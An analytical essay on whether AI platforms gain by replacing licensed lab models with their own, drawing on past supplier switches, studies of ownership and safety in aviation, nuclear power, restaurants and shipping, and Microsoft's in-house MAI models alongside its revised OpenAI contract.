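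Yahoo and Microsoft loosened their search agreement in April 2015 with the *Eleventh Amendment to Search and Advertising Services and Sales Agreement*. Yahoo's share of revenue rose to 93%, and from that October either company could end the deal on four months' notice, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft SEC filing reveals details of new Yahoo-Bing search agreement*. Yahoo then signed a contract with Google that let it choose which searches to send, with no minimum, according to eWeek's *Yahoo Spells Out Plans to Use Google to Power Search Results*. Yahoo had built its own search engine and given it up, but having two suppliers gave it much of the flexibility it wanted.

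### Apple Maps

The iPhone came with Google's maps from its launch in 2007 until September 2012, when Apple replaced them with its own in a software update. Google's Android phones, by then the iPhone's main competitor, had offered spoken turn-by-turn directions since 2009, but the iPhone's version of Google Maps still did not. The technology site AllThingsD reported at the time that Google wanted more prominent branding and a place for its location-sharing service in return for providing the directions, and that Apple worried about how much data Google collected from iPhone users.

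Apple had bought several small mapping companies since 2009 and licensed much of its data from others, including TomTom. It did not publish the total cost. The new app had the directions that the old one lacked, but it also put towns in the wrong place, left out public transport routes and showed distorted images of bridges and roads. Nine days after the release, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised in an open letter and suggested that customers use competing maps while Apple improved its own. In December, police in Victoria, Australia, warned drivers not to rely on the app, which had placed the city of Mildura about 70 kilometres from its real location, after several drivers became stranded in a national park.

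Apple probably could have waited to replace Google's maps, since The Verge reported that the companies' agreement had more than a year left. If Apple had introduced its own maps more slowly and kept Google's as the default, many of the errors would have reached fewer people. Google released its own iPhone app that December, so users could choose between the two. Apple spent years rebuilding its maps from data it collected itself, and finished the new American map in January 2020.

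### Apple's processors and modems

Apple used Intel processors in its Macs from January 2006 and announced in June 2020 that it would replace them with its own. It wanted chips that did more work for the same power, and Intel had repeatedly been late with its new manufacturing process. Apple already had a strong design team, having bought the chip designer P.A. Semi in 2008, reportedly for $278 million, and designed the iPhone's main processor since 2010. Sales of more than a billion phones had therefore paid for much of the design work before Apple applied it to the Mac.

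The first Macs with Apple's chips went on sale in November 2020, and Apple stopped selling the last Intel model in June 2023. The new machines were generally faster and had longer battery life. Apple supplied software that translated programs written for Intel Macs, but owners could no longer install Windows directly alongside Apple's system. Apple still depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture the chips and on Arm to license it the basic instruction set.

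Modems, which connect a phone to the mobile network, were much harder to replace. Apple began buying them from Qualcomm in 2011 and sued it over patent royalties in January 2017. Apple moved its new iPhones to Intel modems, but Intel was late with the next standard, 5G. In April 2019 Apple settled with Qualcomm, agreeing to a six-year patent licence and a new supply contract. Qualcomm recorded about $4.7 billion in revenue from the settlement. Three months later Apple agreed to buy most of Intel's modem business for $1 billion and take on about 2,200 Intel employees.

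Even so, Apple's first modem did not appear until February 2025, in the iPhone 16e, one of its cheaper phones. Starting with a cheaper phone limited the damage if the modem had problems. The modem lacked the fastest type of 5G, which works only over short distances. Apple kept Qualcomm's modems in most of its more expensive phones that year, and had extended its contract with Qualcomm to cover phones launched through 2026. Using its own modem also does not remove Apple's need for Qualcomm's patents, which the two companies had fought over.

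### Which lessons apply to AI models

Building time in the table runs from the buyer's first relevant acquisition to its first product. For the Mac, this includes the years Apple spent on phone chips.

| Supplier replaced | Time spent buying | Time to build | Still bought afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher Body | Almost 9 years | None, as GM bought the supplier | Little, as independent suppliers nearly disappeared |
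| Google's search | 3½ years | About 1 year | Image search |
| Google's maps | 5 years | About 3 years | Map data |
| Intel's processors | Almost 15 years | About 12 years | Manufacturing and the instruction set |
| Qualcomm's modems | 14 years, with a gap | 5½ years | Patents, and modems for other phones |

A supplier may also compete with its buyer. Google ran its own search site while it supplied Yahoo, and developed Android while it supplied maps to Apple. AI labs likewise sell their own apps to the people a platform wants to reach. A platform may build its own model even though the licence is cheap, because it fears that the lab will keep the best features for itself. Another risk is that a competitor buys the supplier, as happened to Microsoft with Inktomi.

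Like GM and Apple, AI platforms need scarce experts, and buying a company is often the quickest way to get them. The Fisher brothers' threat in 1934 shows the risk of relying on a few people who keep their knowledge to themselves. An AI team could cause the same trouble, although a platform that can still license a model from a lab is in a better position than GM was.

The comparison fails most clearly on timing. Mobile networks get a new standard about once a decade, so 5G was still current when Apple finished its modem after more than five years. Labs replace their best models within months. Even if a platform took only a year, as Yahoo did, it might match the models that existed when it started but find that the labs had since released several better ones. It would then have to keep paying for new models, and Yahoo's decline after a good launch shows how hard that can be.

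On the other hand, a platform that routes requests among several models can start with one of its own that handles only routine requests, which makes it easier to begin building than it was for Apple. A modem that fails on some networks is a serious problem, and people can't rely on a map anywhere if it leaves out some towns. Yahoo's 2015 contract with Google let Yahoo split its searches in a similar way.

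A small trial through a router might also have spared Apple much of its embarrassment over maps. But a small trial can miss rare failures. Suppose a platform handles 100 million requests a day, sends 1% of them to its new model, and the model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10 million requests. The model would make one such mistake every ten days on average, so there is about a 50% chance that none would occur in a week's trial. If one did occur, someone would still have to notice it. Users can see that a map puts a town in the wrong place, but they may not know that a model has given them dangerous advice or would help someone with an attack.

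These cases offer little evidence about what happens to safety when a supplier loses its say over a release, because Google did not have to approve Apple's maps and Intel did not check Apple's processors for dangerous uses. Boeing's experience with its suppliers is more relevant.

The cases are also not a representative sample. They are famous because a large company made a dramatic change, and three of the five replacements in the table involve Apple, which has far more money and tighter control of its products than most buyers. Long, uneventful supply relationships get much less attention. Coase describes one between GM and A. O. Smith, which made car frames. GM was its main customer and much of its equipment was useful only for GM's cars, so the theory of hold-up would predict a merger, but the two companies worked together for decades without one. Apple has relied on TSMC for years without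 building its own chip factories, and after replacing Google's maps it returned to Google for the models behind Siri.

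## What ownership does to safety in other industries

Replacing a lab's model with a platform's own changes which company saves money by testing less and which company suffers if something goes wrong. It may also mean that one fewer company checks the model before users get it. Economic theory gives reasons to expect either better or worse safety. Evidence from aircraft, nuclear plants, restaurants and oil tankers suggests that ownership often matters less than outside inspection and liability for harm.

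### Cutting costs where the contract is silent

Non-contractible quality is quality that matters but that a contract cannot specify and enforce. A licence can oblige a lab to run a list of safety tests, but it can't easily oblige the testers to follow up an odd result. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines how such quality differs when a government uses its own employees or a private contractor. In its main example, a prison manager can put effort into improving quality or into cutting costs, which also lowers quality. A contractor can make any cost cut that the contract does not forbid, whereas an employee needs the government's approval.

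Suppose the manager could save 8 by hiring fewer guards, which would take effort worth 2 and do 7 of harm to the quality of the prison. Society would lose 1. A contractor would still do it, because it keeps the 8 and doesn't bear the harm, so it gains 6 after effort. An employee would have to bargain with the government over the savings minus the harm, which is 1, and would get at most half of that, too little to justify the effort.

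But employees also have less reason to make improvements. Suppose an improvement takes effort worth 2 and produces a gain of 6 after running costs. The government won't pay a contractor for it without a new agreement, but under that agreement they split the gain equally, so the contractor gets 3, which is more than the effort. If the contractor were instead an employee, the government could carry out part of the idea with someone else. If that part is worth half the gain, the employee can bargain only over the other 3 and gets 1.5, which is less than the effort, so the employee doesn't make the improvement.

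In general, let c(e) be the saving from an amount of effort e, and b(e) the harm to quality. A prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort, and λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on the employee staying. Each party stops cutting costs at a different point:

- Best for society: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1
- Contractor: c′(e) = 1
- Employee: (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1

The contractor cuts costs too much because it ignores the harm to quality, and the employee cuts too little because they receive at most half of the net benefit. Hart and colleagues conclude that contractors are always cheaper, but their quality may be higher or lower. In-house provision is clearly better when cost cutting does a lot of harm and either quality can't be improved much or employees have nearly as much incentive to improve it as a contractor would.

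A lab that licenses its model corresponds to the contractor, and a platform's own model team corresponds to the employees. Under the theory, an in-house team would therefore be less likely to skimp on testing in ways that hurt the platform, but also less likely to invent better tests. This comparison is too favorable to the platform, because Hart and colleagues assume a government that acts for society and so counts all 7 of the harm, whereas a platform counts only the harm that reaches its own business.

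Competition can also give a contractor a reason to protect quality, if customers can judge it and go elsewhere. But a platform can judge whether a lab's model writes good code much more easily than whether it would help someone build a weapon.

### Which tests the companies would pay for

Suppose a test for embarrassing mistakes costs 10 and prevents reputational damage worth 6 to the lab and 6 to the platform. Neither would pay for the test alone, but a company that owned both the model and the product would gain 2 by running it. Separate companies could also split the cost, although each would want to know that the other had not cut corners.

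A test for whether the model would help someone carry out an attack is different because it mainly protects outsiders. Suppose the test costs 20 and saves the two companies 6 each and everyone else 30. The total benefit is 42, but a merged company would count only its own 12, so it wouldn't run the test either.

| Test | Cost | Saves lab | Saves platform | Saves outsiders | Lab or platform alone | Merged company |
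|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing mistakes | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Loses 4 | Gains 2 |
| Help with attacks | 20 | 6 | 6 | 30 | Loses 14 | Loses 8 |

Liability could change whether the attack test is run. The merged company would run it if it expected to pay for at least 8 of the 30 in outside harm, or about 27%. A separate lab that bore all the liability would need to expect to pay for at least 14, or about 47%. Integration therefore lowers the share of outside harm that liability must cover for the test to be run, but it does little for outsiders if there is no liability.

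A platform that trains its own model may not have the same incentives as one that merges with a lab. Part of the lab's loss of 6 comes from the risk of losing other customers, and a platform that uses its model only in its own products has no other customers to lose. If the platform's loss stays at 6, it will skip both tests. But if users who blamed the lab for mistakes now blame the platform, its loss could approach 12, and it would pay for the test for embarrassing mistakes.

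### The value of a second reviewer

When a platform licenses a model, both companies can examine it before release. If each catches 70% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, 9% of those faults (0.3 × 0.3) go undetected, compared with 30% with a single reviewer. A platform's own team would have to catch 91% to do as well alone.

Two companies' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because their testers read the same research and often use the same tests. If each company misses 30% of problems and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. The second company catches about a third of what the first missed if the correlation is 0.5, when both miss 19.5% of problems, and none of it if the correlation is 1.

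A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. If two companies rely on each other and each catches only 40% of faults, together they miss 36%, while one careful reviewer who catches 70% misses only 30%. Two independent reviewers do better than that single reviewer only if each catches more than about 45%.

The arithmetic also assumes that either reviewer can stop the release. A platform that finds a fault in a licensed model can leave the model out of its product, but a lab may have no say over what the platform builds around the model. A joint safety board, such as the one Microsoft and OpenAI set up, can give both companies a say. A second veto also blocks more safe releases. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of them, two independent reviewers together block almost 10%, which gives a platform a commercial reason to prefer only one.

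### More developers and less caution

A platform that starts training its own models also becomes another competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, with more safety slowing it down. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

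Suppose every team knows the others' abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and its closest rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level below 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the rival valued the leader's safe success at half of its own, the leader could choose 0.4 and still be secure. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its rivals' enmity, up to a maximum of 1, where enmity is the share of the prize that a team loses if someone else wins safely.

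The leading team usually has a smaller lead when there are more teams. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is one third with two teams, one quarter with three and one sixth with five. At full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. *Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams can add most to the danger when taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about rivals also makes the race more dangerous.

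The model describes a race with one enormous prize, no customers and no regulator, so its percentages are not forecasts. It still helps distinguish two kinds of in-house AI model. A platform that trains a small model to summarise emails doesn't narrow the gap between the leading labs and puts little pressure on them, but one that tries to match their best models may narrow the gap and add pressure. If that platform also owns a large stake in one of the labs, it loses less if that lab succeeds, which lowers the enmity between them.

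### Boeing's missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at around 16,000 feet, according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout* (2025). Eight people suffered minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, filled an emergency exit that the airline did not use. Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had both worked on that part of the aircraft.

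Spirit built the fuselage in Kansas, with the plug already in it, and sent it by rail to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*, Boeing inspected the fuselage on arrival and found some wrongly installed rivets, and workers had to take out the plug to repair them. Good Morning America reported that Spirit employees replaced the rivets at the factory on 19 September 2023. Nobody put back the bolts that help hold the plug in place, and OPB (2025) reported that it was still unclear who had removed the plug.

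Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close a door plug. None of them was working when someone closed the one that later blew out, according to *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Only one of the 24 people on Boeing's door team had been trained to remove a plug and had done it before. Nobody recorded the work, so there was no quality inspection. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. It also cited weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*.

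The dangerous mistake happened in Boeing's own factory, during a repair that no one inspected. People sometimes cite the accident as an argument against outsourcing because the faulty rivets came from the supplier, but Boeing's inspection had already caught them. If Boeing had owned the Kansas plant, it might have had fewer bad rivets to repair and less confusion between two workforces, but it would still have needed someone to record the plug's removal. A single accident also can't show whether outsourced fuselages are less safe in general.

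A similar problem arises when a platform fine-tunes a lab's model after the lab has tested it. The lab's results describe the model before the change, and the model will be retested only if someone at the platform records the change and recognises that it matters. An in-house model avoids the handover between companies, but one team can still alter it after another has approved it.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

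In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any savings. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't, so that nationwide trends would not distort the result.

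Safety improved after the sales. In a summary of the research, Hausman reports declines in fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the plants' electricity output also rose by 10 percentage points. Hausman's explanation for the safety gains is that an unsafe plant has to shut down, and an owner that sells at market prices loses a lot of profit during a shutdown.

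Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns, a primary measure of reactor safety, after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in the same journal, in *Comment*. The most cautious conclusion is that the sales did not make the plants measurably less safe, though there is only weak evidence that the sales made them safer.

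That is still notable, since the new owners had the incentive to cut costs that Hart and colleagues worried about. The result depended on a regulator that could close a dangerous plant, which made the owner bear part of the cost of harm to outsiders. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant about to close for good, whose owner has few future profits to protect. The data also can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. A count of small incidents is useful only if plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a disaster.

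Incident counts also depend on how fully plants report what goes wrong. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring made French power stations comply better with incident-reporting rules but did not make them take more care. More reported incidents can therefore mean better reporting rather than worse safety. Similarly, an AI company that looks harder for dangerous behaviour will probably report more of it.

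The sales are an imperfect parallel for AI because they changed both who owned the plants and how the plants earned money, and they didn't replace the reactors as a platform would replace a lab's model. For a platform's own model, the closest equivalent to a shutdown is having to withdraw a popular feature. That would hurt the platform, but no American regulator yet has a clear power to require it in the way that the nuclear regulator can order a shutdown.

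### Restaurants that share a name

Restaurant chains come closer to the relationship between a lab and a platform, because several owners share one reputation. The chain owns some restaurants, and independent franchisees own others under the same name. A franchisee that spends less on cleaning keeps all the savings, while the whole chain shares the damage if customers fall ill. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, tested whether franchisees took advantage of this, using 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998.

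Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, but customers almost never saw the results until January 1998, when the county began issuing cards graded A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. The county had decided to do this within a month of a television report that used hidden cameras to expose dirty kitchens. Neither the chains nor the franchisees chose the timing, so Jin and Leslie could compare the same restaurants before and after customers knew their grades.

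Before the cards, restaurants owned by a chain scored about one point higher on average than franchised ones, or 0.6 points higher after adjusting for location, type of food and other differences. At Burger King, the unadjusted gap was 4.89 points. After the cards appeared, the average gap became negligible and Burger King's fell to 0.1. Franchisees had apparently been relying on the chain's reputation, and stopped when each restaurant had its own grade.

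The evidence from restaurants that changed hands is less clear. Before the cards were introduced, 34 restaurants went from a franchisee to the chain, and their average score rose from 79.6 to 80.9. But the average for the 20 that went the other way rose more, from 78.9 to 83.2. New owners of either kind may clean up when they take over. These groups are small, and the comparison across all restaurants is stronger evidence.

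Publishing the grades seems to have mattered far more than ownership. The average score for all restaurants rose from 76.8 before the cards to 89.6 after them. Part of that increase is probably artificial, because until July 1997 inspectors could deduct up to 25 points for their general impression. The improvement was still large, and it happened without giving inspectors new powers to punish restaurants. They could not issue fines and seldom closed a restaurant.

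A strong incentive to protect a reputation doesn't always lead to cleaner kitchens. Food Manufacturing's *Who Owns That Restaurant?* describes a later study of 1,492 quick-service restaurants in the southeastern United States. Family-owned franchises had more health violations, though the researchers had expected fewer because families tend to care about their reputations.

AI users are mostly in the position of diners before 1998. They know the brand, but not how well the model behind an answer did in its safety tests. A platform that adapts a lab's model and advertises the lab's name has the same incentive as a franchisee to spend less on testing. If it uses its own name instead, it can't rely on the lab's reputation. In either case, publishing comparable safety results for each model would help users. It could also give competitors information, but safety results are less useful in a race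 than capability results.

### Who carries the oil

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded in 1990 by greatly increasing shipowners' liability for spills, and most coastal states allowed unlimited liability. Many people in the industry expected the large oil companies to leave shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets. A spill would bankrupt such an operator long before it had paid for the damage.

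*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) shows why the opposite could happen. In its example, a voyage is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which does 1,000 of damage. Low care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance of an accident, while high care costs 10 and cuts that to 1%. The oil company can pay for all the damage, but a contractor has only 500. Let q be the probability that a court makes the oil company pay what the contractor can't. The table gives the two companies' combined expected profit.

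| Who ships the oil | Damage of 1,000 | Damage of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil company, low care | 76 | 56 |
| Oil company, high care | 79 | 69 |
| Contractor, low care | 86 − 10q | 86 − 30q |
| Contractor, high care | 84 − 5q | 84 − 15q |

If the oil company never has to pay for a contractor's accident, hiring a contractor raises their joint profit from 79 to 86 and doubles the chance of a spill. As q, the chance that the oil company has to pay, rises, it wants the contractor to take more care. But it can't observe the contractor's effort, and paying enough to ensure that care would be unprofitable. Its choice is therefore between shipping the oil carefully itself and having the contractor ship it carelessly, and it brings the work in-house once q passes 70%. If a spill does twice as much damage, that threshold falls to about 57%. In this example, higher liability reduces outsourcing only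 when the buyer has a good chance of paying for its supplier's mistakes.

The large oil companies took on more of the shipping. Their share of the crude oil moved by water within the United States rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and stayed above 60% until at least 1996. Brooks compared the United States with Britain, where the law changed little. The large companies' crude shipments there rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year, while the amount they carried on American tankers rose by 114%.

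The doubling in the American figures is surprisingly fast for the year the law passed, and some of it may reflect changes in who counted as a ship's operator. The share of the tanker fleet that the companies owned went from 31% in 1989 to 30% in 1990, and reached 42% only in 1996. Both sets of figures can be correct, because a company can operate a ship that it leases. But the slower rise in ownership is more convincing evidence that companies integrated, though it came partly from independent owners reducing their fleets.

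Some companies responded by trying to limit their liability. Exxon moved its shipping into a subsidiary with a different name, Texaco took its name off its tankers, and Ashland sold its tanker business on the Great Lakes. Brooks also cites earlier research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who attributed a roughly 20% rise in the number of small American corporations to firms avoiding liability. *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, a dissertation on the same subject, objects that existing economic models leave out many important features of oil spill law. Liability can evidently push companies towards integration or away from it, depending on how easily they can shift the cost to someone else.

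Tankers and barges spilled an average of about 830,000 gallons a year from 1991 to 1996, down from 3.7 million a year between 1983 and 1988. Integration can't explain the whole drop, because the number of spills had been falling since 1980, ships were carrying less domestic oil, and the law required new tankers to have double hulls. Oil companies that still hired independent ships also began inspecting them much more thoroughly, which gave them some of the control that ownership would have brought.

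A platform that licenses a model today resembles an oil company with a low q. The California and New York statutes place duties on the developer, and it is unclear how often a court would hold a platform responsible for a supplier's model. By Brooks's argument, platforms that became liable for the models in their products would probably inspect their suppliers more closely or build their own models. Platforms also have more money than most labs, so the threat of large damages should influence them more. But even the largest platform could not pay for all the harm from a true catastrophe, so its incentives in that case would resemble the small shipowner's.

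### When integration would make a model safer

None of these industries directly tests what happens to safety when a buyer replaces a supplier's product with its own. The best evidence for integration comes from the restaurants, where the company with the most to lose from a bad reputation ran slightly cleaner kitchens. The tanker evidence also favors integration, but only because the law made it hard for oil companies to leave the cost of a spill with someone else. The reactor sales are a reason not to assume that a more commercial owner will be more careless.

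Integration is most likely to hurt safety when it removes a check that was working. Boeing caught the rivets in Spirit's fuselages partly because the fuselages came from another company and Boeing routinely inspected deliveries. A platform may be less suspicious of a model built by its own team. In the earlier example, if the lab and the platform each caught 70% of faults and their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the platform's team would have to catch more than 80% alone to make up for losing the lab's review. It might manage that if it has better access to the model and knows exactly how the product will use it. It is less likely to if the executives who want the cheaper model also decide how long testing takes.

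An outside inspector could supply the missing second review, and works best with the power to stop a release, as the nuclear regulator can stop a reactor. Publishing inspection results can work even if the inspector lacks that power, as it did for the restaurants, but only for risks that customers care about when they choose a product. Users may well avoid a model that gives bad medical advice, but they have little personal reason to avoid one that would help a stranger carry out an attack, so limiting that risk has to depend mostly on inspection and liability.

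## Microsoft builds models to replace some of OpenAI's

Microsoft has announced more than a dozen models of its own since June 2026, and some now do work in Excel and GitHub Copilot that larger licensed models used to do. Yet it has less reason than most platforms to train its own models. It owns about 27% of OpenAI, has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, and since April 2026 has paid OpenAI no share of its revenue. Under the break-even rule, a platform should keep licensing a model if the licence costs little more than the computing.

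### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by October 2025. In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the assistant Copilot, and OpenAI's API ran only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

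The contract also capped the compute that Microsoft could use to train a model of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. OpenAI also had the sole right to declare that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. A declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, which economists would call a hold-up risk, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

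The companies have revised the contract at least three times since the start of 2025. The table compares the terms announced in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Through 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
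| Where OpenAI can offer its API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| Revenue sharing | Through 2030 | Until a panel confirms AGI | Microsoft pays none; OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own frontier training | Under a compute cap | Free, with high compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's technology | No announced change |

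The October revision made a serious in-house programme possible by allowing Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone has declared AGI, compute thresholds apply, but Microsoft described them as much larger than the systems used to train today's leading models. An independent panel must verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end by 2030 at the latest. The October terms don't count model weights, architecture or fine-tuning code as part of those methods, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them. This arrangement is closer to licensing the weights than to using a model through a lab's interface, so OpenAI would find it hard to cut Copilot off from a model Microsoft already holds.

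The April revision made the licence cheaper, but it also lets OpenAI sell through Microsoft's cloud rivals, though OpenAI's products still normally launch first on Azure. Customers who want OpenAI's models no longer have to choose Microsoft, so Microsoft needs something else to set Copilot and Azure apart.

### From one reasoning model to a family

Microsoft had tried to build a competing model before. In March 2024 it hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection, including Suleyman, and paid $650 million for rights to its intellectual property. The Information then reported that Suleyman was overseeing a large model called MAI-1, which Microsoft meant to compete with the best from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Copilot continued to depend on OpenAI's models.

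Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the revised contract. Microsoft presented seven models for reasoning, programming, images, speech and transcription at its Build developer conference in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* calls the reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1, its flagship.

MAI Thinking 1 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. The amount of computation per token depends mostly on how many parameters are used, so the model costs much less to run than one of the same size that uses them all, though the servers still have to hold the whole model in memory.

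Microsoft trained it without distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another's answers. Microsoft had distilled some of its earlier small models from OpenAI's. In the technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) says it left all text generated by language models out of its own pre-training data and tried to filter such text out of the material it collected elsewhere. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that a distilled model inherits the design choices of the model it imitates and adapts poorly to new situations. Training from scratch probably has a contractual benefit too. A model built without OpenAI's technology should not fall under the compute thresholds, and Microsoft can keep using it after 2032 whatever happens to the licence.

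MAI Thinking 1 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. In a blind comparison across 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model. Microsoft made MAI Thinking 1 available in public preview in August, and by November it was comparing its newer models with Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model.

The smaller models have had more effect on Microsoft's products. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 5 billion active parameters, so it does about a seventh as much arithmetic per token as MAI Thinking 1. Microsoft added it to GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, in June. The company then trained a copy further in a practice version of Excel, using grades on the model's attempts at tasks to adjust its weights.

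Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that, in real use, programmers accepted its coding model's suggestions about 10% more often than those of GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model used 10% fewer tokens in the median case. Its users were 6% more likely to come back on several days than users of the OpenAI model, and 11% more likely than users of Anthropic's. Microsoft had made its model one of the defaults in its code editor, which might explain some of the difference in return visits but is less likely to explain why people accepted more of the suggestions.

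In Excel, Microsoft's model matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, according to user feedback. That is impressive for such a small model, and platforms are likely to build their own models for this kind of routine work first. But user feedback is a limited measure, because users who don't notice a wrong formula won't complain about it.

In November 2026 Microsoft released seven more models, including ones for code, cybersecurity and images. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares several of them with the labs' models. It compares the code models on coding and the cybersecurity model on a single benchmark, CyberGymE2E.

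| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Relative quality | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Higher | Less than 2% per task |

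A small difference in quality can mean many more failures. If a lab's model completes 95% of a company's tasks, a model with 96% of that success rate completes 91.2%, and failures rise from 5% to 8.8%. Still, a customer could try Microsoft's model first, at a twentieth of the price, and pay for Opus only when it fails. That saves money if the cheaper model succeeds in more than one in 20 attempts, ignoring the cost of checking the answers and the time lost.

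### How much of Copilot has moved

Microsoft first switched peripheral features to its own models. By July 2026 it was using its own image model in Bing and PowerPoint and testing its transcription model in Teams. It had also started sending some text requests to its own models when they were cheaper or when a customer's data had to stay in a particular place. But OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026).

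The move was still a trial at that stage. According to reports that month, it covered tens of thousands of prompts a week, which is tiny for a company of Microsoft's size. Suppose the number was 100,000, each prompt used 10,000 tokens, and Microsoft saved $2 per million tokens. The total saving would be about $100,000 a year, less than the salary of one engineer.

That count can't include GitHub Copilot, because later in July Microsoft reported that millions of developers had been using MAI-Code-1-Flash. Microsoft was then working on similar models for Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot's chat feature. Since July, public evidence has shown much more about which products use the in-house models than about how often they use them. By late November, Copilot could use models from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft's models probably handle a substantial share of everyday programming and a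 much smaller share of Copilot use as a whole, but a precise figure would be a guess.

### A quarter of the compute and a lag of months

On 15 October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, with 80 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion. Suleyman told employees the same day that it performed better than the model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed only a quarter of the compute. Business Insider first reported the remarks. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Microsoft had privately compared how well the two models predicted patterns in data, using confidential information about OpenAI's model. Both models in the comparison had finished only the first stage of training, so the claim did not mean that Microsoft had a better product than GPT-5.6.

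OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs report a common measure of how well their models predict text, called log-perplexity, on which lower scores are better. In November, Suleyman replied that Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). He described this as "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6, a weaker claim than the one he had made to staff. Microsoft's model did better than GPT-4, which scored about 0.91, but worse than OpenAI's newest models, which score below 0.8.

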